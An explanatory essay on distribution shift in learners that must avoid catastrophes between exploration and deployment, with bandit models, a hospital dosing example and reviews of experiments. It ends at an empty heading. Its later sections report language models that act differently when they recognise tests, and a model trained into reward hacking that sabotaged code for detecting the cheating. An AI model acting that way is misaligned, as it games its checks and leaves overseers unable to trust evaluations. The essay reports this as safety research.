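# Distribution shift between exploration and deployment in learners that must avoid catastrophes

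## What does it mean to learn from catastrophes before deployment?

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system learns from and the inputs it meets in use. For example, a classifier that learned to read traffic signs from daylight photographs faces distribution shift when it runs at night. Usually the shift only lowers accuracy, which engineers notice and repair, but some systems can cause harm that nobody can repair. A natural precaution for these systems is to start with an exploration phase, in which they can make their worst mistakes harmlessly, either in a simulator or in front of human judges who only read what they propose. In the deployment phase that follows, the system acts for real and must almost never cause a catastrophe. But the inputs it practised on are never exactly the ones it will meet, so a system that has learned to avoid catastrophic mistakes in exploration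 may still make them in deployment.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), defined a catastrophe as an event that one would not accept even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word for any irreparable mistake. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) keeps that definition and gives two examples. A car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving better afterwards, and a medical robot cannot undo a fatal error in surgery.

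Much of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from its mistakes. Its guarantees typically bound regret, the shortfall of the learner's payoff from that of the best available policy. Plaut and colleagues point out that most algorithms with such guarantees try more or less everything and recover from whatever goes badly. Everyday training has a related weakness. Developers usually train for average performance, which stays excellent even if an assistant fails disastrously in one conversation out of a billion. The Alignment Research Center warns in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that training this way can leave the probability of rare and very harmful outputs more or less uncontrolled.

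In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano later described a setting in which distribution shift is not much of a worry. He calls a setting low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, its developers retrain it on the new data, and the total loss during adaptation is small. His formal target is that over T decisions, the system's total loss relative to one that does what people want should be at most of order ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. If a single catastrophic decision can do more harm than all the good the system will ever do, the bound may still hold, but ρ is so large that the bound is useless.

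### Christiano's problem

In the 2016 post, an agent acts over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle can judge whether any given transcript is catastrophic. Christiano suggests a quality-assurance analyst for this role. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. The agent cannot consult the oracle while acting, because an analyst would not have time to review each proposed action. A single catastrophic transcript from real interaction counts as failure of the whole run.

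The quality of a learning algorithm then depends on its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward assuming no such failure. For reward, the agent has to do as well as the best policy in some class that never makes a catastrophic decision. This standard is a little lower than usual because the agent need not match a policy that earns more by risking catastrophe.

That is the online version. In the batch version, the learner first receives a large number of training episodes, and catastrophes in those episodes are not penalized. It is judged only on its reward and probability of catastrophe at test time. This setup already separates exploration from deployment, but it does not specify how the test episodes relate to the training episodes.

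This approach depends heavily on the oracle. A human may be an adequate judge for a weak system, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, so Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. With such a judge and unlimited calls to it, the problem is easy in principle, because one could run the agent in every possible environment and train away each catastrophe. That search would take exponentially long, so adversarial training approximates it with less computation by using an opponent to look for bad cases.

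### Can any policy be safe?

Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what nature does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the post that this is a somewhat strong assumption. Suppose the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes. If the oracle would label some observation catastrophic, such as a monitor showing that a patient has died, then some environment produces that observation whatever the agent does. No policy is safe in that environment, so the problem has no solution. Shah thought one could fix this either by limiting what the environment can do or by having the oracle judge the agent's actions too. He suspected that judging actions would amount to asking whether they were knowably going to cause something bad.

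A commenter called rmoehn pointed out in reply that Christiano's text does contain such a condition. The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Shah answered that training under such an oracle aims to prevent only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen, which is a weaker goal than preventing all of them. Shah also said the post should have flagged this condition as a necessary property of the oracle. rmoehn agreed.

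Shah seems right about this. The plausibility condition keeps the problem from being impossible, but much of the difficulty then lies in deciding in advance which observations are plausible, meaning those the agent can fairly be expected to encounter. If a hospital buys a medicine that no training transcript mentioned, most pharmacists would say that a prescription for it is a plausible observation, and would hold the system responsible for the dose.

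In the same thread, Shah and Wei Dai also discussed whether the problem needs separate treatment. Shah had suggested that a corrigible agent (roughly, one that helps its overseers and accepts their corrections) would know enough to avoid disasters. Wei Dai replied that if developers didn't consider the worst case, they could end up with an agent that looks corrigible on the training distribution but does something malign after deployment. Shah accepted the point.

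### The Carey and Taylor model

Ryan Carey wrote up an idea of Jessica Taylor's in *Online Learning 2* (2016), which gives the batch problem a mathematical form. It is a bandit problem, so named after slot machines: a learner faces several arms and must find a good one by pulling them. Each arm is a candidate policy, written i or j. There is a finite set of inputs x. Following arm i on input x brings a reward R(x,i), at most some constant b, and a catastrophic risk C(x,i), which one can read as the chance that the arm's action there is catastrophic. The payoff combines them:

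M(x,i) = R(x,i) − C(x,i)/τ

The risk tolerance τ is a small number, and a catastrophe that is certain to happen counts as a loss of 1/τ units of reward. The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, discusses a τ on the order of 10⁻²⁰, at which no realistic amount of reward makes up for a single catastrophe.

The exploration phase lasts T steps. At each step the learner picks an arm, draws inputs, and observes a reward and a risk. It may draw the inputs from the distribution it expects in deployment, from one that concentrates on dangerous inputs, or from both. Catastrophes are acceptable at this stage because they happen in simulation or because human overseers only evaluate them. (Carey notes that they are no longer acceptable if the system can escape its simulation.) After step T the learner commits to one arm, which is judged by its mean payoff on the deployment distribution p. Regret is the gap between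 this payoff and the highest mean payoff of any arm. The goal is a regret below some small ε, with high probability, after as few steps as possible.

Carey and Taylor avoid Shah's objection by assuming that at least one arm has zero risk on every input. They also assume that the learner knows p, though Carey wrote that p could be difficult to know. In the sequel, he called the first model oversimplified because it has a fixed distribution of examples and is cleanly divided into phases.

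A less obvious difference from Christiano's problem is in how safety is judged. Christiano asks for safety under anything nature might plausibly do, while Carey and Taylor score an arm by its average over p. An arm can therefore get a perfect safety score even if it would kill a patient on an input to which p assigns zero probability.

### A dosing assistant

Suppose an assistant proposes drug doses in a hospital, and one prescription in a million combines two medicines in a way that makes the usual dose lethal. The learner has two arms. The checking arm looks for the interaction and lowers the dose when it finds it, but it sometimes delays a harmless prescription, so its average reward is 0.9. The plain arm always proposes the usual dose and gets a reward of 1 unless the interaction is present. With τ = 10⁻⁸, one death cancels the reward from a hundred million good prescriptions. The plain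 arm's mean reward is then 1 − 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸, or −99, far below the checking arm's 0.9. A learner that never encountered the interaction would pick the plain arm, because its observed average would be 1.

Several distributions are in play. The assumed deployment distribution, p, holds the learner's belief about which prescriptions will arrive. An arm's catastrophe probability under p is its risk averaged over p, that is, the sum of p(x)C(x,i) over all inputs, and for the plain arm this is 10⁻⁶. The risk distribution qᵢ is the distribution of inputs given that arm i has caused a catastrophe:

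qᵢ(x) = p(x)C(x,i) / (catastrophe probability of arm i under p)

For the plain arm, q puts all its weight on the interaction. q is undefined for an arm that never fails, because there is no catastrophe to condition on.

The learner has only a guess, q̂, of q. The guess has a grain of truth if, for some known constant a, q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/a for every input x. For example, if q̂ for the plain arm splits its weight evenly between the interaction and ordinary prescriptions, a is 2.

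Now the hospital moves the assistant to another ward. The interaction is ten times as common there, and doctors also prescribe a new drug that never appears under p. The inputs now follow the deployment distribution, p\*. A density ratio is an input's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another, and B is the largest value of p\*(x)/p(x). The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have positive probability under it.

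| Input | p | p\* | p\*/p | Checking arm | Plain arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prescription | 999,999 in a million | the rest | below 1 | safe | safe |
| Dangerous interaction | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | safe | catastrophe |
| New drug | 0 | above 0 | no finite value | unknown | unknown |

Without the new drug, B would be 10. The plain arm's catastrophe probability would rise to 10⁻⁵, and the checking arm's would stay at zero. With the new drug, there is no finite B, because part of p\* lies outside the support of p. A better guess at q would not help either, because the formula for q has p(x) as a factor. This makes q zero on the new drug however lethal an arm's dose is, and the grain-of-truth condition does not constrain q̂ there. A learner could satisfy every assumption of the 2016 model and still never draw the new drug in exploration.

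### Deliberate and unintended mismatch

Exploring on q̂ deliberately creates a mismatch with deployment, because random testing is very slow at finding rare failures. Confidence that a failure rate is below ε requires at least 1/ε episodes, according to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018). A car company that considers one at-fault accident as bad as 100 million faultless miles are good would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles. One of the paper's agents, a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. For the dosing assistant, there is a 37 percent chance that a million prescriptions drawn at random from p would never include the interaction.

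Oversampling the dangerous inputs solves that problem but distorts the average. Suppose the interaction makes up half of the exploration draws. The plain arm then fails half the time, which overstates its catastrophe probability by a factor of 500,000. The learner corrects this with an importance weight, a density ratio that converts an average under one distribution into an estimate of the average under another. Here the weight is p(x)/q̂(x), which for the interaction is 10⁻⁶ divided by ½, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half the draws fail and each failure counts for 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the weighted average is the correct 10⁻⁶. Uesato and colleagues state that, for the estimate to be unbiased, the sampling distribution must give positive probability to every input that has positive probability under the target distribution and on which the agent can fail.

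The gap between p and p\* is the unintended mismatch. A learner that knew p\*(x) could correct for it in the same way, weighting by p\*(x)/q̂(x), at least for inputs that q̂ covers. But the learner doesn't know p\*. It chose q̂ and believes p, so it can only compute p(x)/q̂(x). Weighting by that ratio also gives no sign that anything is wrong. In the new ward it still returns 10⁻⁶ for the plain arm, which is an accurate estimate for the assistant's previous hospital, not its current one.

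All of these ratios compare how often inputs occur, so they don't measure a change in which action is right for a given input. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet, but the prescription record lists only the number of tablets. Every input is as common as before, so p\* equals p and each density ratio is 1, yet a dose that was safe last month now kills. The function C has changed, and the 2016 model holds C fixed. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the right answer concept shift, but which one a given change counts as depends partly on what the record contains. If the hospital adds tablet strength to each prescription, the stronger tablet becomes a new input outside the support of p, much like the new drug. *Online Learning 3* is more general on this point because it lets an adversary pick a new reward function and a new risk function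 at every step.

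## Why can a policy that was safe in exploration fail in deployment?

When the dosing assistant moved to a new ward, the dangerous interaction became more common and a new drug appeared. A policy that was safe in exploration can also fail without such a change in its inputs, because deployment lasts longer than exploration.

### Rare failures without any shift

Suppose an arm fails with probability ε on each input, independently, and exploration draws n inputs from exactly the distribution that deployment will use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find out how large ε could still be, statisticians look for the value that would make a clean record a 5 percent event:

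(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, which gives ε ≈ 3/n. This 95 percent upper bound is known as the rule of three. After a million prescriptions without a death, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million.

At the bound, N deployment inputs produce 3N/n catastrophes on average. If the assistant handles a million prescriptions in exploration without a catastrophe and then 100 million in deployment, the bound still allows an average of 300 deaths. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe in N inputs below δ, a developer needs ε to be below about δ/N, and confirming this takes about 3N/δ trials without a catastrophe. For δ = 1 percent, exploration has to be 300 times as long as deployment.

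For example, Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who watched 100,000 of its episodes would have had a 40 percent chance of seeing no fall, but a million further episodes would produce about nine falls.

The rule of three also assumes that the developer chose the arm before testing it. The guarantee is weaker if a learner tests many arms and keeps one that never failed. Suppose it tests 20 arms, each with a true failure rate of 3/n. Each arm has a 5 percent chance of getting through n trials without a failure, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does. A bound that holds for all 20 arms at once can allow each arm only a 0.25 percent chance of passing, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n.

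### Inputs that exploration missed

The n in the rule of three counts fresh inputs, and a long exploration phase may contain few of them. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents for a million episodes on five-by-five grids, each with a goal worth +1 and one square of lava worth −1. In the harder version, an agent saw only the squares near it and had to move to uncover the rest. The researchers then tested the agents on grids the agents had never seen, treating running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe.

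The standard algorithm was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. DQN agents could perform perfectly on their training grids and still walk into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 different grids. The training and test grids came from the same distribution and followed the same rules, so there was no distribution shift in the strict sense. But a million episodes on 1,000 grids contain only 1,000 distinct starting situations. The agent had trained on all of them, so avoiding lava there was weak evidence that it would avoid lava on other grids.

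Training in more varied environments can prevent this failure. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10,000 training environments were enough for perfect generalization in similar grids. They also reduced catastrophes in their own grids by averaging nine separately trained networks and by adding a classifier that blocked actions it labelled dangerous. Averaging five agents did not help significantly in a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. They suspect that the results differed because of timing. On the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun it is the jump, after which nothing the character does in mid-air can save it.

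When the deployment distribution p\* differs from p, some inputs that an arm handles badly may become more common. The largest density ratio, B, limits how much this can raise the arm's catastrophe probability, but there is no such limit for inputs outside the support of p. Robotics engineers often try to avoid the problem by widening p. In domain randomization, they vary properties such as mass, friction and delay in the simulator, hoping the real robot will fall within the range.

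*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of randomization on 18 simulated control tasks, using three learning algorithms. One test systematically changed the normal physics. The changed conditions were outside the range of training conditions at the two lowest levels of randomization, partly inside it at the middle level and fully inside it at the two highest. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, but how much depended on the task, the algorithm, the amount of randomization and the test conditions. Widening the range of training conditions therefore did not reliably improve even average performance, and the study measured only that, without counting catastrophes.

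### Policies that agree on every explored input

Exploration records only how a policy behaves on the inputs it encounters. A policy that is safe on those inputs but dangerous on others can produce exactly the same record as a policy that is always safe, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart. Further exploration rules out some dangerous policies, but others remain consistent with the record until exploration covers every possible input.

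*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions with n possible inputs and k possible outputs, where a learner has observed the outputs for m inputs. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit these observations. For any unobserved input, each of the k outputs is given by kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them, an equal share. If the inputs are prescriptions and the only outputs are "safe" and "dangerous", then for any given new prescription, half of the functions that fit a perfect safety record output "dangerous".

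One worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict what 0 maps to. The rule f(x) = x fits these observations and gives 0, the answer most people would choose. The rule f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits just as well and gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are evenly divided among the 19 possible values of f(0).

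This argument against trusting a tested policy seems too strong, because it would also show that nobody can learn anything, yet people and machines do generalize. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that any learner that generalizes must start with an inductive bias, a preference among the functions that fit the data, which experience alone cannot supply. They defend a bias towards rules that a short program can express when it has access to the information already at hand, and they cite preliminary evidence that neural networks have a similar bias.

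A bias toward simpler rules helps against a policy that is safe only while E holds. Describing E takes extra program length, so "always safe" would usually be the simpler rule. The bias helps much less when a simple but wrong rule matches safe behavior throughout exploration. For example, "propose the usual dose" is simpler than "check for interactions first", and both give the same answer for every ordinary prescription.

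A well-known early example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agents had learned something closer to the second rule. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the skill carries over to new inputs but the intended goal does not. Moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels made the agents collect it much more often, so a few examples can be enough, provided the developers know which two rules they need to separate.

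Inferring people's goals from their behavior has the same ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They add that this is harmless if all of those reward functions would lead to the same outcome in the intended use. A change of environment can make the outcomes differ. Demonstrations in one environment don't constrain the reward for events that cannot happen there, so two reward functions may lead to the same actions until deployment makes such an event possible.

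If several policies fit the training inputs, which one does training produce? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, model a system as a mixture of fixed policies with weights wᵢ. Training raises or lowers a score ηᵢ for each policy, and the weights are proportional to exp(ηᵢ). If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training inputs and the mixture earns J = Σ wᵢrᵢ, following the gradient of J changes the scores at the rate

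dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum r\* eventually falls to zero. For two policies i and j that both earn r\*, the logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − J), where J is the mixture's reward. As long as J is below r\*, training therefore increases the lead of whichever policy started with more weight. The rate does not depend on how either policy behaves on other inputs.

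The researchers also tested this with a language model. They marked each of 375 multiple-choice questions with a label, A or B, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate two characters in equal proportion. "Alice" answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, using only questions labeled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, so its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B, although the questions under both labels were identical.

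The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different reading and science tests replaced the labels. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the two policies themselves and do not expect natural failures to look much like this. Their result shows that training can improve performance on one set of inputs by selecting a policy that fails on another, but not how often ordinary training does so.

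### Policies that change their own inputs

In the Carey and Taylor model, every policy faces inputs from the same distribution. But in a task with many steps, a policy's actions partly determine its later inputs. For example, the dose a policy chooses affects the patient's next blood test. Each policy then has its own deployment distribution, and data collected under one policy may be of little use for evaluating another.

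This problem was analyzed early in research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, by Ross and Bagnell in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the expert visited. Its first mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, and from then on it may make a mistake at every step. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t can therefore lead to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Weighting each total by its probability and adding them up gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes when εT is small, compared with εT for a policy that recovers after each mistake. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and T at 1,000, the expected number is about 48 without recovery and 0.1 with it.

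In a 2011 paper, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed the effect in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A policy that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off the track. More laps from the human did not help, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover. In their method, DAgger, the learner drives and the human supplies the correct steering for each situation it gets into. The learner then retrains on all the examples collected so far. After 15 rounds it no longer fell off the track. DAgger requires an exploration phase in which driving off the track is harmless, and a human who can say what to do in situations that a good driver would never reach.

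An agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes can forget how to as it keeps training. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) described this cycle in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. The agent trains on data that include catastrophes and becomes safe, so the new data it collects contain almost none. As these data come to dominate training, the network loses what it had learned about danger, and its policy can drift back to the old mistakes. A neural network can forget in this way because updates for common situations also change its estimates for rare ones, which would not happen in a learner that kept a separate entry for every situation.

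In a simple game built to show this, a player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and each step moves it about 0.01 to the left or right, with some noise. It earns more the higher it stands, but beyond 1 it falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right until it reaches some threshold and then turn back. A DQN quickly learned nearly this policy. But as training went on, it alternated between the good policy and one that always moved right, and its rate of falls settled at a constant level instead of shrinking.

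A similar failure occurred in Cart-Pole, a standard task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A typical DQN had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues then added a second network that predicted whether a catastrophe was near, and subtracted a penalty proportional to that prediction from the agent's reward. Half of the second network's training examples always came from the moments before past catastrophes, even when catastrophes had become rare. Some agents with the second network survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, adding the network raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

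A system that keeps learning in deployment can go through this cycle, unlike an arm that stops learning when exploration ends. Christiano proposed handling distribution shift in low-stakes settings by retraining on the new data. Where catastrophes are possible, that retraining could erase what the system learned in exploration unless developers keep the old failures in the training set.

### People who react, and systems that recognize tests

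People also change their behavior in response to a policy. Suppose pharmacists used to catch 99 of every 100 dangerous drug interactions before the prescription reached the dosing assistant. After a year without an accident, they trust the assistant and stop checking. The assistant's good record has caused a distribution shift, and dangerous interactions now reach it 100 times as often.

An attacker can cause a much larger shift. The plain arm in the hospital example fails on one random prescription in a million, but an attacker who discovers the interaction can submit it every time. The interaction's density ratio is then a million, and the arm's average safety under p offers no protection. This is why some guarantees in learning theory assume that an adversary picks the inputs.

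A system may also behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a system evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on any signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. The signal need not be explicit or reliable, and an unusual style of prompt could be enough. The dependence may be strategic or an accident of training, such as overfitting to the format of the tests. His results cover both cases, because both produce the same behavior during the test.

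He shows that passing a finite set of tests then establishes only that a system's policy complies under test conditions, and policies that do so can differ without limit elsewhere. To show that real systems can have such policies, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation. The model diverged when the prompt only implied one. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) similarly argues that even wider testing and attempts to provoke bad behavior cannot rule out such conditional policies, as long as the tests contain clues that they are tests.

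The argument depends on that leak, because a system that could not tell test inputs from real ones could not treat them differently. Only the other causes of failure would then remain. Santos-Grueiro concludes that outside observation cannot settle the matter in general and that evaluators need other evidence, such as signals from inside the model.

Barzdukas and colleagues built two larger models whose behavior depends on recognizing the type of task. One handled six kinds of task, and reinforcement learning on any three made it refuse the other three. In the other, each task carried a year from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model for 2025, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. The researchers present this as a weakness in the idea that developers can simply keep training a deployed system. Each round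 may fix the behavior developers have already seen but leave the next period's behavior unchanged.

### Safety training in current language models

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case in a large commercial laboratory, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

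The researchers then gave the model standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps on its own. Someone who had explored only with chat prompts would have judged the model safe. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. This fits the CoinRun result, in which examples from the missing region separated policies that had looked alike. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary models. The failure of the safety training to carry over to agentic tasks is more worrying, because that training was standard.

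If developers could predict such failures, they would not have to wait for them to happen. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They strengthened one trait at a time in three language models and measured how much all the others changed, which they call spillover. One method was supervised fine-tuning on 50 example responses. The table shows how well various forecasts ranked the spillover from this fine-tuning. A score of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relation.

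| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in human psychology | 0.32 |
| Assuming that A affects B as much as B affects A | 0.18 |

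The best forecast required running the experiment on other models first. This could be useful because a developer can try a training set on a cheaper model before using it on an expensive one. Reasoning about the outcome worked less well. When the models predicted their own changes, they got the direction right 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the spillover was also unwelcome, as training for cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used another language model to score the responses, so individual results are uncertain. They also measured shifts in average tendencies, and a forecast that ranks those shifts correctly could still miss a response that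 occurs once in a million conversations.

### When training elsewhere helps

A mismatch between training and deployment does not always make a policy worse. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared agents on 60 variants of three simple video games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They made some variants noisy by randomly changing the probabilities of what happens after each move. One group of agents trained and played in the noisy game, while another trained in the original game and then played in the noisy one. In many cases the second group scored higher. The name comes from tennis, where a player may learn the strokes better indoors, without wind.

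The researchers averaged over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect also appeared without artificial noise. In Pac-Man, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts did.

Bono and colleagues listed every combination of situation and action that each group had tried. Training in the other game tended to help or do no harm when the two groups had tried mostly the same combinations. In the games where training elsewhere did worse, the share of combinations that only one group had tried was larger on average. This suggests that a developer can gain from a cleaner simulator if the agent still encounters the situations it will face in deployment. The hospital example, with its new drug, would not meet that condition.

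These experiments measured average reward. In Pac-Man, losing a life subtracted 200 points and finishing the game added 500. With these values, a group can lose more lives and still have a higher average. If the risk tolerance is as low as the dosing assistant's, the group with the higher score could easily be the worse choice.

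## How can a learner explore on one distribution and be safe on another?

At the dosing assistant's risk tolerance, one death in a hundred million prescriptions cancels an arm's entire reward. A few thousand ordinary prescriptions per arm are too few to measure a death rate that low. In *Online Learning 2*, Carey and Taylor let the learner explore on inputs it believes are dangerous and then correct for that choice of inputs. They prove that an arm that scores well in this exploration also has a very low catastrophe probability under p, the distribution the learner expects in deployment.

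### The cost of exploring on ordinary inputs

Suppose there are K arms and every reward lies between 0 and b. The goal is to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose mean payoff is less than ε below the best arm's. (The post mistakenly puts the success probability below 1 − δ.) The obvious method is to draw inputs from p, average each arm's payoffs, and keep the arm with the highest average.

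The payoff R − C/τ can be anywhere from −1/τ to b, a range of width W = b + 1/τ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent draws can stray from the true mean when all that is known about the draws is their range. The probability that the average is too high by ε/2 or more is at most

exp(−2n(ε/2)²/W²) = exp(−nε²/(2W²))

and the same limit holds for an average that is too low. The learner can only pick an arm that is ε or more below the best if the best arm's average is too low by at least ε/2 or some worse arm's average is too high by at least ε/2. There are at most K such events, so the chance of a bad choice is at most K exp(−nε²/(2W²)). Setting this equal to δ gives the number of draws per arm:

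n = (2W²/ε²) ln(K/δ)

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, show how to remove K from the logarithm. Their algorithm, Median Elimination, works in rounds. It samples all the surviving arms equally often, discards those whose averages fall below the median, and then repeats this with a tolerance three quarters as large. The smaller tolerance requires about 16/9 as many draws per arm, but only half the arms are left, so (ignoring the logarithm) each round costs 8/9 as much as the one before. The rounds therefore add up to a finite multiple of the first, and the total number of steps is of the order of

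K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²

With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = 10⁻⁸, two arms and δ = 1 percent, the simpler formula gives about 10¹⁹ draws per arm. A simulator that handled a million prescriptions per second would need more than 300,000 years for each arm.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved a matching lower bound in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, so no method can do much better in the worst case. But the worst case involves payoffs that often land at both ends of the range, whereas with catastrophes almost every draw gives an ordinary reward and a huge loss is very rare.

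In *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023) analyze rare large gains instead of rare large losses, as when an advertisement almost never leads to a sale but earns a great deal when it does. Each arm gives a reward of order 1/γ^α with probability of order γ^α, where γ is small, so its mean stays moderate however rare the sales are. Their bounds imply that the number of draws needed grows like 1/γ^α, the reciprocal of the probability of a sale. This suggests that for catastrophes the number would grow like 1/τ. The formula above has a square because it uses only the range of the rewards.

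The learner could also avoid the square with a cruder test, drawing inputs from p and discarding any arm that ever causes a catastrophe. An arm with a catastrophe probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ would very likely fail within 480 million draws, which is a long test but feasible in a fast simulator. At τ = 10⁻²⁰, the value Carey and Taylor discuss in their sequel, the same test would take about 5 × 10²⁰ draws. So even the better methods become impractical for a small enough τ if they draw inputs from p.

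### Weighting the risk and capping the penalty

Carey and Taylor's learner makes two draws at each step. It draws an input x from p to observe the chosen arm's reward, and a second input x′ from the guessed risk distribution q̂ᵢ to observe its risk. Dangerous inputs are now much too common, so it multiplies the observed risk by the importance weight p(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′). Dividing by τ turns the result into a penalty:

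p(x′)C(x′,i) / (q̂ᵢ(x′)τ)

Let Pᵢ be arm i's catastrophe probability under p. The penalty averaged over q̂ᵢ is exactly Pᵢ/τ, the amount the original payoff subtracts for the arm's risk.

Weighting alone still leaves τ in the penalty, however. By the definition of the risk distribution, p(x)C(x,i) equals Pᵢqᵢ(x), so the penalty for a single draw is Pᵢ/τ times qᵢ(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′). The grain-of-truth condition limits this ratio to a, so a single penalty can be as large as aPᵢ/τ. For an arm that fails on every input, that is a/τ, which is larger than the 1/τ that weighting was meant to avoid.

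The learner therefore stops counting a penalty beyond a fixed size. The capped payoff is

Sᵢ = R(x,i) − min{a(ε + b), p(x′)C(x′,i)/(q̂ᵢ(x′)τ)}

It lies between −a(ε + b) and b, and running Median Elimination on it takes a number of steps of the order of

K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε²

The count no longer depends on the risk tolerance. A learner can discard information about very large penalties because it only needs to know that a dangerous arm is worse than a safe one, not how much worse. The theorem shows that the cap doesn't make a dangerous arm look acceptable.

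### The theorem and its proof

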